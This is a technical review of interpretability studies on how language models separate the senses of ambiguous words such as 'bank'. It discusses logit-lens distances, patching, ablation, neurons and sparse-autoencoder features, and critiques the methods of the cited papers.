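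The result also depends on which senses are tested. The money sense of "bank" can be a noun or a verb, as in "the savings bank" and "they bank their savings", but the ordinary river sense is a noun. Changing that noun into a verb therefore makes the river sense unlikely, even if the network represents word class and sense in entirely separate directions. A fair test would change word class within the money sense, and include words like "work", which mean nearly the same thing as a noun and as a verb.

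## At which layers do the two senses separate?

The state at "bank" starts out the same in every sentence and ends up different, so comparing it layer by layer can show where the two senses separate. Scott and colleagues did this in GPT-2 Small (12 layers), Llama-3.2-3B (28 layers) and Qwen2.5-32B (64 layers). The states for the two senses were furthest apart in the middle layers and then moved closer together, while the predictions computed from them kept diverging. Some of this pattern may come from how they measured it.

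### Reading a prediction from a middle layer

A model normally computes a prediction only after its last layer. With a technique called the logit lens, a researcher treats the state at an earlier layer as if it were the final one and turns it into a prediction there. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, describe it as leaving out everything that later layers would add. Writing $x^{(\ell)}$ for the state after layer $\ell$, $F_k$ for what a later layer $k$ adds, and Norm for the rescaling that comes before the last matrix $W_U$, the two sets of logits are

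$$\text{output} = \mathrm{Norm}\Big(x^{(\ell)} + \sum_{k>\ell} F_k\Big)\, W_U, \qquad \text{lens}_\ell = \mathrm{Norm}\big(x^{(\ell)}\big)\, W_U.$$

The last matrix works on states in the form the last layer produces, and earlier states may have a different form. In two of the models that Belrose and colleagues tested, the lens's top prediction in more than half the layers was often the input word. They therefore proposed a "tuned lens", which first passes the state through a transformation trained to reproduce the model's final prediction. Scott and colleagues kept the standard lens because they thought this training favours the eventual output over what a middle layer contains.

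Similar predictions in the early layers are therefore weak evidence that a model has not yet separated the senses of "bank", because the information may be there in a form that the last matrix can't decode. *PatchLens* (2026) adds that later layers may overwrite a word that ranks first at layer 10, so the lens also doesn't show what the model will eventually predict.

### Distances fall while predictions diverge

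Scott and colleagues compiled 190 sentence pairs for homonyms and 97 for polysemes that have acquired a newer sense, such as "mouse" and "cloud". Claude Sonnet 4.5 drafted the sentences and the researchers edited them. For each model, they kept only the pairs in which its next-word predictions differed enough between the two sentences, leaving 156 to 167 homonym pairs and 86 to 94 polyseme pairs.

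At every layer, they measured the cosine distance between the two states at the target word and the KL divergence between the two predictions from the lens. The table gives the results for homonyms in early, middle and late layers, and those of a patching experiment described below.

| Model | Distance between states | Divergence of predictions | Overlap after patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.069, 0.215, 0.167 | 2.08, 10.70, 16.45 | 0.34, 0.79, 0.97 |
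| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.48, 0.55, 0.48 | ranks 0.14, 0.46, 0.82 | 0.28, 0.73, 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.38, 0.63, 0.42 | ranks 0.14, 0.53, 0.89 | 0.23, 0.66, 0.95 |

(The distances are means for GPT-2 and medians for the other two. Some divergences in the larger models were infinite, so Scott and colleagues ranked the values instead. A rank of 0.82 is higher than about 82% of them.)

Scott and colleagues overstate the pattern when they write that the predictions differ most exactly where the states are closest together. In GPT-2, the late states are still more than twice as far apart as the early ones, and in Llama the early and late distances are about equal. In Qwen, the distance rises again in the last layer. Scott and colleagues also chose the boundaries between early, middle and late layers after looking at their first results, which could exaggerate the rise and fall.

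Polysemes followed nearly the same pattern, with distances of 0.064, 0.188 and 0.153 in GPT-2. Scott and colleagues conclude that models handle related and unrelated senses in the same way. But their list of homonyms includes "shop" as a noun and as a verb, whose meanings are plainly related, so the comparison doesn't fully separate related senses from unrelated ones.

### Why the two measures can disagree

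Suppose that only two words can come next, "water" and "loan", and that the model gives them these scores (invented) in a river sentence and a money sentence:

| Scores in the two sentences | Cosine distance | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) and (0, 2) | 1.00 | 1.52 |
| 10 added to every score: (12, 10) and (10, 12) | 0.02 | 1.52 |
| First scores multiplied by 5: (10, 0) and (0, 10) | 1.00 | 10.00 |

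Softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Adding the same large number to every score almost eliminates the cosine distance between the two senses' scores but leaves the predictions unchanged. Multiplying every score by the same number greater than one makes the predictions more extreme but leaves the cosine distance unchanged. The cosine distance can therefore fall while the divergence between the predictions rises, even if the difference between the senses hasn't changed.

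Something like the shared addition does occur in real models. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) measured how similar the states of randomly chosen words were. In GPT-2, their average cosine similarity was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and rose to almost 1 in the last layer. The late states of all words therefore point in nearly the same direction, so the distance between two uses of "bank" shrinks too. After subtracting this baseline, Ethayarajh found that the states of a word in different sentences became less alike with depth and did not converge again.

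The fall from 0.215 to 0.167 in GPT-2 could therefore reflect a change that affects every word. Scott and colleagues acknowledge that they subtracted no baseline but argue that the omission does not matter. They cite later studies in which unrelated words were most alike in the middle layers, which would make the raw distances understate the separation there. The results of those studies conflict with Ethayarajh's figures for GPT-2, and only a baseline from the same sentences and layers could settle the question for this experiment.

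The divergence figures seem too large. If the divergence is measured with natural logarithms, a value of 16.45 means that the words GPT-2 predicts in one sentence are typically about 14 million times less likely in the other. That is hard to believe, since "and" or "is" could follow "bank" in either sense. When Scott and colleagues selected their sentences, they treated a divergence of 0.5 as enough to call the predictions distinct.

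One possible explanation is that they left out the rescaling step. They describe multiplying the state directly by the last matrix, whereas Belrose and colleagues rescale it first, as does *LogitLens4LLMs* (2025), which adapts the lens to Llama and Qwen models. States tend to get longer as each layer adds to them. Without rescaling, longer states produce larger scores and more extreme predictions, as in the last row of the table above. This explanation would fit the infinite divergences in Llama and Qwen, which Scott and colleagues attribute to late predictions that put nearly all the probability on one token.

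If this is what happened, the divergence partly measures the length of the states, and the size of its increase means little. The predictions probably still diverge with depth, because the early states are so similar and pairs were included only if their final predictions differed.

### What the patching experiment shows

Scott and colleagues also patched the state at the target word from one sentence into the other, one layer at a time. They measured how much the model's ten most likely next words overlapped with those for the sentence that supplied the state. In GPT-2, the overlap was 0.34 for patches in early layers, 0.79 in middle layers and 0.97 in late layers. Patching in the opposite direction gave almost the same figures.

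The late result is expected from the architecture. In a left-to-right model, a state patched at "bank" after the last layer can't affect predictions at any later word, because no attention head remains to carry it there. An overlap close to 1 in the late layers therefore means that Scott and colleagues read the prediction at the patched position. The state there after the last layer fully determines the prediction, so replacing it must produce the other sentence's prediction exactly. Swapping "the steep bank" with "the muddy bank", where the sense is the same, would have the same effect.

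Their second measure magnifies this effect. It divides how far the patched prediction has moved from the original one by how far it still is from the prediction it should match:

$$\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{patched} \,\|\, \text{original})}{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{patched} \,\|\, \text{source})}.$$

As the patched prediction approaches the source prediction, the denominator approaches zero and the ratio grows without limit. For homonyms in GPT-2, the median ratio rose from about 0.1 in early layers to between 820 and 1,033 in late ones, mostly because the denominator became very small.

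The early result also needs a baseline. When choosing the sentences, Scott and colleagues allowed the two original predictions to overlap by up to 0.4, so an overlap of 0.34 after an early patch may be hardly more than the overlap before it.

The results from the middle layers are more informative because attention heads in the remaining layers can still copy from the original cue. After a patch in layers 4 to 8 of GPT-2, which leaves three to seven layers, about 78% of the top ten words still matched the sentence that supplied the state. By these layers, the state at the target word must already contain much of the information that determines the next word, and later copying from the cue doesn't undo the patch. This fits the earlier experiment on Gemma, in which blocking attention to the cue lowered accuracy only in the first half of the layers.

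### Where the cue stands in the sentences

The patching experiment is informative only if the text before the target word differs between the two sentences. Scott and colleagues give the example "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing", where the text before "bank" is the same. The state at "bank" is therefore identical at every layer, and swapping it would change nothing.

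But this pair isn't in the paper's list of sentences. The patching experiment's pair for "bank" is "The steep bank holds the water" and "The local bank holds my money", where the cues "steep" and "local" come before "bank". The other patching pairs also differ before the target word, so the experiment is valid in this respect.

The lens experiment used other sentences and does have this problem, since the main cues for "bank" follow the word. Two other pairs are "I need a pen for writing" with "I need a pen for pigs", and "They have a cast for acting" with "They have a cast for healing". The sentences in each pair are identical up to and including the target word, so the distance and the divergence there must both be zero. Yet Scott and colleagues list both pairs as having passed their test of distinct predictions in all three models. Either they ran the test at a later word for these pairs,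 or the list contains errors. Two pairs out of about 160 would barely change the averages, but if the main measurements also came from a later word, they wouldn't show how the state at the target word changed.

As with "scroll" earlier, the target word in many of the patching sentences changes its part of speech as well as its sense. Roughly three quarters of the homonym pairs used for GPT-2 have this problem, such as "the big brown bear" and "she could not bear". The results therefore don't show how much of what the patches transfer is meaning rather than part of speech.

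Scott and colleagues checked whether changes in word order could explain the distances. In Llama, they compared the homonyms with words in reordered sentences, such as "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". The homonyms were further apart at every layer, with a median distance of 0.546 in the middle layers, compared with 0.223 for the reordered sentences. Word order alone therefore does not fully explain the distances. But the reordered sentences mostly contain the same words, while the homonym sentences have few words in common. A better control would compare a word used in the same sense but surrounded by different words, such as "bank" in "the muddy bank" and "the grassy bank".

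### Comparing uses with the same sense

Ma, Xie and colleagues (2025) included this control in *Exploring Layer-wise Representations of English and Chinese Homonymy in Pre-trained Language Models*. They tested 21 models, with up to 8 billion parameters, on homonyms with two unrelated meanings. Language models wrote ten sentences for each meaning, and linguistics experts checked the sentences.

For each layer, Ma and colleagues calculated how similar a word's states were when the sense was the same and when it was different. They used the angle between states, so that similarity is 90 minus the angle in degrees, and subtracted a baseline from randomly chosen words. Their disambiguation score is

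$$D = (s_{\text{same}} - b_{\text{same}}) - (s_{\text{cross}} - b_{\text{cross}}),$$

where $s$ is the average similarity for pairs with the same or different senses and $b$ is the corresponding baseline. If a layer pushes all uses of "bank" apart equally, whatever their sense, the score stays the same. It rises only if different senses move further apart than different uses of one sense.

The table shows the layer with the highest score in five of the models, with the score in brackets.

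| Model | Layers | Best layer, English | Best layer, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12 | 9 (9.57) | 6 (1.93) |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 48 (15.83) | 29 (2.53) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 6 (16.86) | 23 (6.66) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 8 (13.99) | 10 (6.89) |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 24 | 12 (25.32) | 15 (6.79) |

No depth was best for all models. The English score peaked early in Llama. In GPT-2 XL it peaked in the last layer, which is the opposite of a late return. Llama's best layer for Chinese was very different from its best layer for English. Larger models did not consistently score higher in either language.

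Llama-3.2-3B and the smallest GPT-2 appear in both studies. For GPT-2, the disagreement is smaller than it looks. Scott and colleagues count layers from 0, so layer 9 in the table is their layer 8, which belongs to their middle group. But for Llama, Ma and colleagues found the best separation in a layer that Scott and colleagues classify as early. The studies also used different sentences, and the layer where two uses of a word are furthest apart need not be the one that best separates its senses.

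DeBERTa, which reads in both directions, had the highest English score, well ahead of models about 16 times its size. Ma and colleagues see this as a strength of bidirectional models. Some of the advantage probably comes from cues after the target word, which only a bidirectional model can use at that word's position.

Half of the homonyms had two meanings in the same word class, and half had meanings in different classes. The models separated meanings better when they were in different classes, so Scott and colleagues' many noun–verb pairs are probably easier to separate than two noun senses of "bank". In English, the advantage for different classes was almost always clearest at an earlier layer than the one with the best overall score. The models may therefore use grammatical evidence earlier than some other evidence about meaning, though this is only a correlation.

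Ethayarajh's results give another reason for the control. The words whose states varied most across sentences included "the", "of" and "to", which are hardly ambiguous. Ethayarajh concluded that this variation depends more on the variety of contexts a word appears in than on how many senses it has. A large change in a word's state between sentences may therefore have little to do with disambiguation.

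### What happens when a layer's state is removed

In their last experiment, Scott and colleagues set the state to zero in one layer at a time, leaving the first few layers intact. They measured how much of the distance and the divergence disappeared in later layers.

The models responded differently to ablation. GPT-2 lost nearly everything after ablations in the first half of the network, but only about 10% of the distance after ablations near the end. Qwen lost nearly all of both the distance and the divergence after ablations up to about layer 30, and progressively less after later ones. In Llama, the distance fell by only about 8% after early ablations, 14% after middle ones and 4% after late ones, while the divergence fell by 95% to 100% throughout. Scott and colleagues found no explanation in the models' design, since Llama and Qwen are more similar to each other than either is to GPT-2.

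These results don't show which layers do the disambiguation. Setting the state to zero at layer 5 also erases what layers 0 to 4 contributed. To test layer 5 itself, one would remove only what that layer adds. Models may also differ in how they respond to an all-zero state, which is unlike the states they normally process.

### What the mismatch means for other ablations

The contrast between distance and divergence in Llama suggests that experiments measuring disambiguation by distance alone may not show how a model's predictions change. The score in the Pythia ablations described earlier, for example, measures how well cosine distances predict human ratings. Removing a head could leave this score almost unchanged but alter the words the model predicts after "lamb", or lower the score without affecting any prediction. *Capacity Constraints and the Multilingual Penalty for Lexical Disambiguation*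 (2026) uses the same score to compare models trained on one language with models trained on several.

However, a late layer that brings all pairs closer together by the same factor would not lower the score. If every distance in a layer shrinks by half, a straight line predicts the ratings exactly as well as before, so $R^2$ doesn't change. The score falls only if the distances change relative to one another, for instance if pairs with different senses move together more than pairs with the same sense. This may be why the larger Pythia model could have its highest score in its last layer.

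How well the distances between a model's internal states match its behaviour also depends on which behaviour is measured. Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) had eight instruction-tuned models choose the most similar words and give free associations, using a vocabulary of 5,000 words. The similarity choices matched the distances much better than the free associations did. The tasks didn't involve ambiguous words in sentences, but the results suggest that the weak correlation Capone and colleagues reported may not hold for every kind of question.

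The small effect of ablating heads in the larger Pythia model is therefore weak evidence that those heads don't matter. A fuller test would also measure how each ablation changes the probability of words that fit only one sense, such as "chops" or "bleated" after "lamb".

### Why a layer profile doesn't identify a circuit

Different circuits could produce the same layer profile, because even a perfect profile would show only how much information about the sense the state contains at each depth. Suppose the river and money senses of "bank" separate sharply at layer 6 in two models. In one, a single head in layer 6 might copy the cue to the position of "bank". In the other, a head in layer 3 might mark "bank" as a noun, a head in layer 5 might copy the cue in a form that hardly changes the distance between the senses, and a neuron in layer 6 might respond only when both the noun mark and the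 cue are present.

Even removing the layer 6 component wouldn't distinguish the two models, because the separation would disappear in both. Removing the heads in layers 3 and 5 would distinguish them. It would have little effect in the first model, but in the second, removing either head would eliminate the separation.

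## Do single neurons or learned features stand for one sense?

The state at "bank" is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and perhaps only a few of them depend on whether the text is about rivers or money. Researchers have looked for this dependence in MLP neurons and in the features that sparse autoencoders learn. Some of these depend strongly on the sense, but many more respond to "bank" in either sense.

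### Ambiguous words and polysemantic neurons

The term "polysemantic" resembles "polyseme" but describes neurons rather than words. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated properties of the input, such as legal language and the names of vegetables. A neuron that responds to both "river bank" and "savings bank" can look polysemantic when it only detects the word "bank".

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in small networks trained on artificial data. In one experiment, a network had to compress five features into two numbers. When the features were often active, it kept only the two most important. When each feature was inactive 90% of the time, it kept all five, as directions pointing to the corners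 of a pentagon. These directions overlap, so one active feature looks like slight activity in others, but features that are rarely active seldom interfere with each other.

Two features can even share one number. In an example from Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, one feature adds 1 to the number and the other subtracts 1:

$$h = f_1 - f_2.$$

A later layer can recover the first feature as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and the second as $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$. This fails only when both are active, because they cancel out. River and finance features might suit this arrangement, since few sentences are about both. A linear readout, such as a simple probe, does much worse, explaining at most half of the variance in either feature.

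Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose two features lie along perpendicular directions, each aligned with one neuron. Rotating both directions by 45° makes both neurons respond to both features. The features still don't overlap, so Shi and colleagues don't count this as superposition.

Arora, Li and colleagues applied the idea to word senses before transformers existed. In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (2016), they studied systems that give each word one fixed vector. They showed that an ambiguous word's vector is approximately a weighted sum of vectors for its senses, and that they could roughly recover the sense vectors from it. The row for "bank" in a language model's embedding matrix is also a fixed vector, so it may already contain both senses. In the made-up network described earlier, "bank" likewise started with both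 a finance and a river coordinate. If a model's embedding does contain both senses, its layers only have to strengthen one or weaken the other.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation vector $x$ in two steps. The first turns it into a much longer list of feature activations $f(x)$, and the second uses this list to rebuild the original vector as $\hat{x}$:

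$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big((x - b_{\text{dec}})\,W_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = f(x)\,W_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each row of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts the weights and constants to make the following quantity as small as possible:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k f_k(x).$$

The first term measures the SAE's error in reconstructing the vector. The second penalizes each active feature in proportion to its activation, which pushes most activations to zero. Developers limit the length of the rows of $W_{\text{dec}}$, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty by making the activations tiny and the rows very long. In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025), an SAE with the default settings turns the 768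 numbers of a GPT-2 Small state into 24,576 features, of which 531 are active on average.

Neither term refers to word senses or to how the model uses the vector. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the state in "river bank" extends 3 units along a direction for the word "bank" and 4 units along a perpendicular direction for watersides. An SAE with a feature for each direction is penalized for 3 + 4 = 7 units of activation. With a single feature for river banks, pointing in the same direction as the state, it is penalized for only 5. But an SAE has a limited number of features and can't have one for every combination. The same states may therefore lead an SAE to learn either one feature per sense, or one feature for the word and others for topics.

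In *MetaSAEs* (2026), an ordinary sparse autoencoder (SAE) had a single feature for "too" in both "too hot" and "me too", and another for cookies in recipes and on websites. An SAE trained with an additional penalty had separate features for these senses. A feature that mixes two senses may therefore result from how the SAE was trained rather than from the model confusing the senses.

Features tend to be more specific than neurons. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, listed the 80 units of Gemma-2-2B that were most active for each of four word classes. About 38% of the listed units appeared on all four lists, compared with about 18% for the features of a sparse autoencoder. Fereidouni and colleagues point out that such counts are crude, because a unit can be active for both nouns and verbs but at clearly different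 levels. The counts also do not prove that superposition made the units less specific, because methods of this kind can find interpretable features even without superposition, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

A single feature can sometimes separate the uses of a word very well. In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) used a related method on BERT and found a feature for "left" as a verb, meaning "departed". At the input, its activation was about the same for all uses of "left". By layer 4, a simple classifier using only this activation could identify the verb with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 96.5%, compared with 96.3% for a version of BERT trained specifically to label word classes. But "left" changes its word class along with its meaning, so this result may not be strong evidence that a feature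 can separate two noun senses of "bank".

### Does sharing a word or sharing a meaning matter more?

In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) measured how much of the overlap between neurons comes from the word itself. They took 407 nouns and verbs from SemCor, each with two clearly different senses, and compared MLP neuron activations at the target word in pairs of sentences. The target words in each pair were the same or different, and so were their meanings. The table shows the four combinations with invented similarity values.

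| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "river bank", "muddy bank" (0.50) | "river bank", "savings bank" (0.40) |
| Different word | "river bank", "riverside" (0.20) | "riverside", "lender" (0.10) |

To compare the effects of word and meaning, they calculated the ratio

$$R = \frac{S_{\text{word}} - S_{\text{meaning}}}{S_{\text{both}} - S_{\text{neither}}},$$

where each $S$ is the average similarity of pairs that share only the word, only the meaning, both or neither. In the invented example, sharing the word adds 0.30 and sharing the meaning adds 0.10, so $R$ is 0.5. A value of 0 would mean that both matter equally, and 1 would mean that only the word matters.

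In all nine models, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, sharing a word produced more overlap than sharing a meaning. In GPT-2, $R$ fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last. If the two effects add up, sharing a word accounted for about 87% of their total in the first layer and 65% in the last. The result also held for 20 nouns in Wikipedia sentences, so it doesn't depend on SemCor's old texts.

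Some of this is unavoidable, because the embedding of "bank" remains part of the state in both senses. In ordinary text, the cue also often comes after the target word, so a left-to-right model can't use it there. GPT-2 mostly reduces the effect of the word, since $R$ is 0.713 for the embeddings alone, 0.735 in the first layer and 0.629 in the second. Ait Hou and Hwa argue instead that the network amplifies the effect, but they base this on the small rise in the first layer.

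Their paper also reports a small "interaction term", which could easily mislead a reader interested in circuits. In a two-by-two design, the usual definition is

$$I = S_{\text{both}} - S_{\text{word}} - S_{\text{meaning}} + S_{\text{neither}}.$$

It measures whether sharing a meaning adds more similarity when the word is also the same. In the invented example it is zero, because sharing a meaning adds 0.10 in both rows. Ait Hou and Hwa found absolute values below 0.04 in every model and conclude that the effects of word and meaning are additive. But 0.04 isn't negligible for the largest model, where the difference between sharing a word and sharing a meaning was only 0.041.

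The term concerns word form and meaning in a similarity score, not interaction between parts of the network. In the made-up network, the neuron could respond to "river bank" only after one head copied the cue and another marked the noun. Components can depend on one another in this way even if $I$ is zero, because none of the four similarities involves removing a component.

### Sense-selective and sense-blind neurons

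To sort the neurons, Ait Hou and Hwa calculated a selectivity index for each neuron and word. It is the difference between the neuron's average activations in the two senses, divided by how much its activation typically varies within a sense:

$$\mathrm{SSI} = \frac{|\mu_A - \mu_B|}{\sigma}.$$

A neuron counts as sense-selective if its index is above 2, and as sense-blind if its index is below 0.5 and it is more active than most neurons. In the smaller models, fewer than 1% of neurons per layer were sense-selective for a typical word.

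Some of these may have passed by chance, because the index is calculated from only 5 to 15 sentences per sense. If activations follow a normal distribution, about 1.3% of neurons with no real preference would score above 2 for a word with five sentences per sense. With ten sentences per sense, which is close to the average, about 0.03% would.

SAE features gave similar results. Of the features active at an ambiguous word, 18% to 36% were sense-blind, depending on the layer and the model (GPT-2 or Pythia-410M). In GPT-2, the proportion was nearly the same for an SAE with four times as many features. Ait Hou and Hwa interpret these features as blending the senses of a word.

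A feature can be sense-blind, though, without being faulty or representing the word. A feature that detects nouns would respond equally to both senses of "bank" and still have a single, clear meaning. The paper's main example is a GPT-2 feature that was sense-blind for 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "dance". Ait Hou and Hwa say it encodes word form, but it was active on 47.5% of all inputs, so it can't identify any particular word.

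They also looked, without using sense labels, for neurons that respond reliably to one word and much less to others. In GPT-2, 67.3% of these word detectors were sense-blind and 0.1% were sense-selective. This is better evidence that some neurons represent the word regardless of its sense, although the 67.3% would be more informative if compared with the proportion of sense-blind neurons in general.

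### Testing neurons on the sentences used to choose them

Ait Hou and Hwa then trained probes to identify a word's sense from different groups of neurons. The probes were 91.1% accurate with sense-selective neurons, 68.9% with randomly chosen neurons and 41.9% with sense-blind neurons. Probes trained to identify the word itself were around 85% accurate with all three groups.

The difference between selective and blind neurons is probably exaggerated. Each probe was trained on all the sentences but one and tested on the one left out, but the paper describes no separate sentences for choosing the neurons. If the selectivity index used every sentence, the test sentence had already helped determine which neurons went into each group. The selective group would then include neurons that differed between the senses only by chance in that small sample.

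The score of 41.9% may be a symptom of this, since it is below the 50% expected from guessing between two equally common senses. Suppose a neuron has activations of 1 and 3 in two river sentences and the same in two money sentences. The averages are equal, so the neuron counts as sense-blind. Leaving out the river sentence with activation 3 changes the river average to 1, while the money average stays at 2. A classifier that picks the nearer average will wrongly label the omitted sentence as money, and it will also mislabel each of the other three when they are left out in turn. Choosing neurons whose averages match across the whole sample can therefore produce a score below chance. The 68.9% score for random neurons doesn't have this problem.

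Ait Hou and Hwa also ablated neurons to test whether GPT-2 uses this information. For 53 words, they replaced the activations of 142 neurons per group with their averages, at the target word and in all layers at once. They then measured the change in perplexity, which is higher when the model predicts the text worse. The specificity in the last row is the absolute difference between the two changes.

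| Ablated neurons | Selective for sense A | Selective for sense B | Sense-blind | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change for sense A | +0.55 | +0.10 | −0.07 | −0.64 |
| Change for sense B | −0.10 | +2.62 | +0.17 | −0.32 |
| Specificity | 0.66 | 2.52 | 0.24 | 0.32 |

Ablating the neurons for sense B clearly made the model worse at sentences with that sense and hardly affected the others. The result for sense A is much less convincing, because ablating random neurons changed perplexity by more (0.64), though in the other direction. The paper's main claim, that selective ablation is 6.6 times as specific as sense-blind ablation, rests on an average of these two unequal results. Again, the paper doesn't describe using separate sentences to choose the neurons.

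A further test, which did use held-out sentences, measured whether GPT-2 preferred words that fit the sense, such as "loan" or "shore" after "bank". GPT-2 was right 73% of the time. Ablating the selective neurons lowered its accuracy by 8 percentage points, while ablating the sense-blind ones lowered it by less than 1 point. This is the best evidence in the paper that the selective neurons matter for the model's predictions. However, they may matter less in larger models. In models with up to 345 million parameters, ablating selective neurons changed the predictions 3 to 5 times as much as ablating the same number of other neurons, but in models with 12 to 13 billion parameters, it changed them only 1.2 to 2.1 times as much.

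### Does the strongest feature change with the sense?

Minegishi and colleagues tested SAEs on 1,112 sentence pairs from the Word-in-Context dataset. The two sentences in each pair share a target word, which has the same meaning in half the pairs and different meanings in the other half. For each pair, they checked whether the feature with the highest activation at the target word was the same in both sentences. Ideally, it would stay the same when the meaning does and change when the meaning changes. The table gives the results for three publicly available SAEs.

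| Model the SAE was trained on | Same meaning, same feature | Different meaning, different feature | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 94% | 38% | 66% |
| Pythia-70M | 72% | 32% | 51% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 74% | 30% | 52% |

In GPT-2, the strongest feature changed in 38% of the pairs with different meanings but only 6% of those with the same meaning, so it was related to the sense. In Gemma, the figures were nearly equal, at 30% and 26%. Gemma is newer and larger than GPT-2, so the small gap probably reflects the SAE or the test rather than a failure to distinguish the senses.

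The test's main weakness is that it considers only the strongest feature. Suppose a feature for the word "bank" has an activation of 9 in every sentence, while a waterside feature and a finance feature each reach 4 in the appropriate context. The SAE would separate the senses perfectly and still fail every pair with different meanings. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that the strongest feature may have nothing to do with the word's meaning, and suggest comparing the whole set of features in future.

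They also checked which next words the strongest feature makes more likely. For "space" in a sentence about astronauts, the top words included "flight" and "gravity". For the space between someone's teeth, they included "layout" and "vacated". But for "ball" meaning a dance, the top item was "oons", which completes "balloons". That feature seems to reflect how a word beginning with "ball" might continue rather than the dance sense.

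Minegishi and colleagues trained further SAEs on different parts of GPT-2 Small. Accuracy in layer 4 rose from 60% to 67% as they increased the number of features, then levelled off. The strongest feature differed between a word's meanings more often from about layer 6 onwards. It also differed more often in SAEs trained on attention outputs than in those trained on MLP outputs or whole states. They conclude that deeper layers and attention help distinguish senses.

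This conclusion is plausible, since attention has to bring in the cue, but the measure behind it is easy to inflate. By their own calculation, if an SAE's features activated at random, its strongest feature would almost always change within a pair, so it would pass almost every pair with different meanings and fail almost every pair with the same meaning. The SAEs for attention outputs did worse on a combined score that rewards keeping the same feature for the same meaning, so their features may just be less stable. In deeper layers, the SAEs also rebuilt the states less accurately and had more active features, which could have a similar effect. Shi and colleagues cite a related problem with other common tests, on which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored almost as well as fully trained ones.

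### A lasting word signal and a weaker sense signal

These findings are consistent with the state at "bank" having a large part that identifies the word and a smaller part that depends on the sense. The part that identifies the word remains useful after the model has determined the sense. For instance, an induction head has to recognise an earlier "bank" to repeat the word that followed it. If the strongest feature usually represents the word, that would explain why it so often stays the same in Minegishi and colleagues' test.

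It would be too simple to say that a few neurons carry the sense and the rest carry the word. Few neurons have a strong preference, but many weak preferences together can also identify the sense, which is why random neurons reached 68.9%. In a test on the 20 nouns of CoarseWSD-20, sense-blind neurons in GPT-2 even reached 83.6%, compared with 89.8% for the most selective quarter of neurons and 88.3% for all neurons. (Always choosing the most frequent sense might also score well there, so 83.6% isn't necessarily impressive.)

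Ait Hou and Hwa also claim that the signal for word identity occupies only a few directions. They report that removing 20 directions from GPT-2's activations reduced the similarity gap between same-word pairs and synonym pairs from 0.119 to 0.047. But according to the same table, the similarity of same-word pairs rose by 0.019 and that of synonym pairs fell by 0.054, which would widen the gap to 0.192. The signs may be reversed, but the paper's text describes the changes the same way, so the claim needs checking.

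It is also unclear whether the selective neurons are involved in disambiguation in general. Ait Hou and Hwa chose them separately for each word, so neurons that separate the senses of "bank" may not separate those of "bat". A neuron that responds more strongly to river banks might respond to anything near water. One could test this by recording the same neuron at "path" in "the river path" and "the garden path". If its activation differed as much between these phrases as it does at "bank" between "the river bank" and "the savings bank", it would represent the topic of the text rather than a sense of "bank".

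## When does disambiguation count as emergent?

People use "emergent" to make at least three different claims about an ability such as picking the right sense of "bank". The ability can appear abruptly as a model gets larger or trains for longer. Several parts of the model can together do something that none of them does alone. Or the parts can have a joint effect that differs from the sum of their separate effects, in which case they interact. Each claim needs its own evidence, because any of them can be true when the others are false.

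### Abilities that appear abruptly

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Scores stay near chance until models reach a certain size and then rise well above chance, so the rise cannot be predicted from small models' results. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still uses this definition but notes that the suddenness is disputed.

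One of Wei and colleagues' examples of emergence is the Word-in-Context test of word senses. With one solved example in the prompt, even the largest versions of GPT-3 and DeepMind's Chinchilla did no better than guessing. GPT-3's developers suggested that its left-to-right design might be the reason, and proposed training a bidirectional model of similar size. But Google's PaLM, which is also left-to-right, beat chance at 540 billion parameters, about three times as many as GPT-3 has.

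This jump probably doesn't mark the size at which models begin to disambiguate words. In a Pythia model more than 1,000 times smaller than PaLM, the distances between states explained over half of the variance in human ratings. PaLM may simply have been better at comparing two sentences, a task that probably also caused difficulty for the Mistral model that Zhou and colleagues tested.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a model gets each token right with probability $p$, and an answer counts only if all $L$ of its tokens are right. If the tokens are roughly independent, then

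$$\text{accuracy} \approx p^L.$$

For a five-token answer, a steady rise in $p$, the probability of getting each token right, from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9 raises exact-match accuracy from 0.03 to 0.17 to 0.59. Multiple-choice scores also distort progress, because they record only which option is most probable, not by how much. These two kinds of score accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored Google's LaMDA on multiple-choice tasks where it had shown jumps, using the probabilities it gave to the options, and the jumps disappeared.

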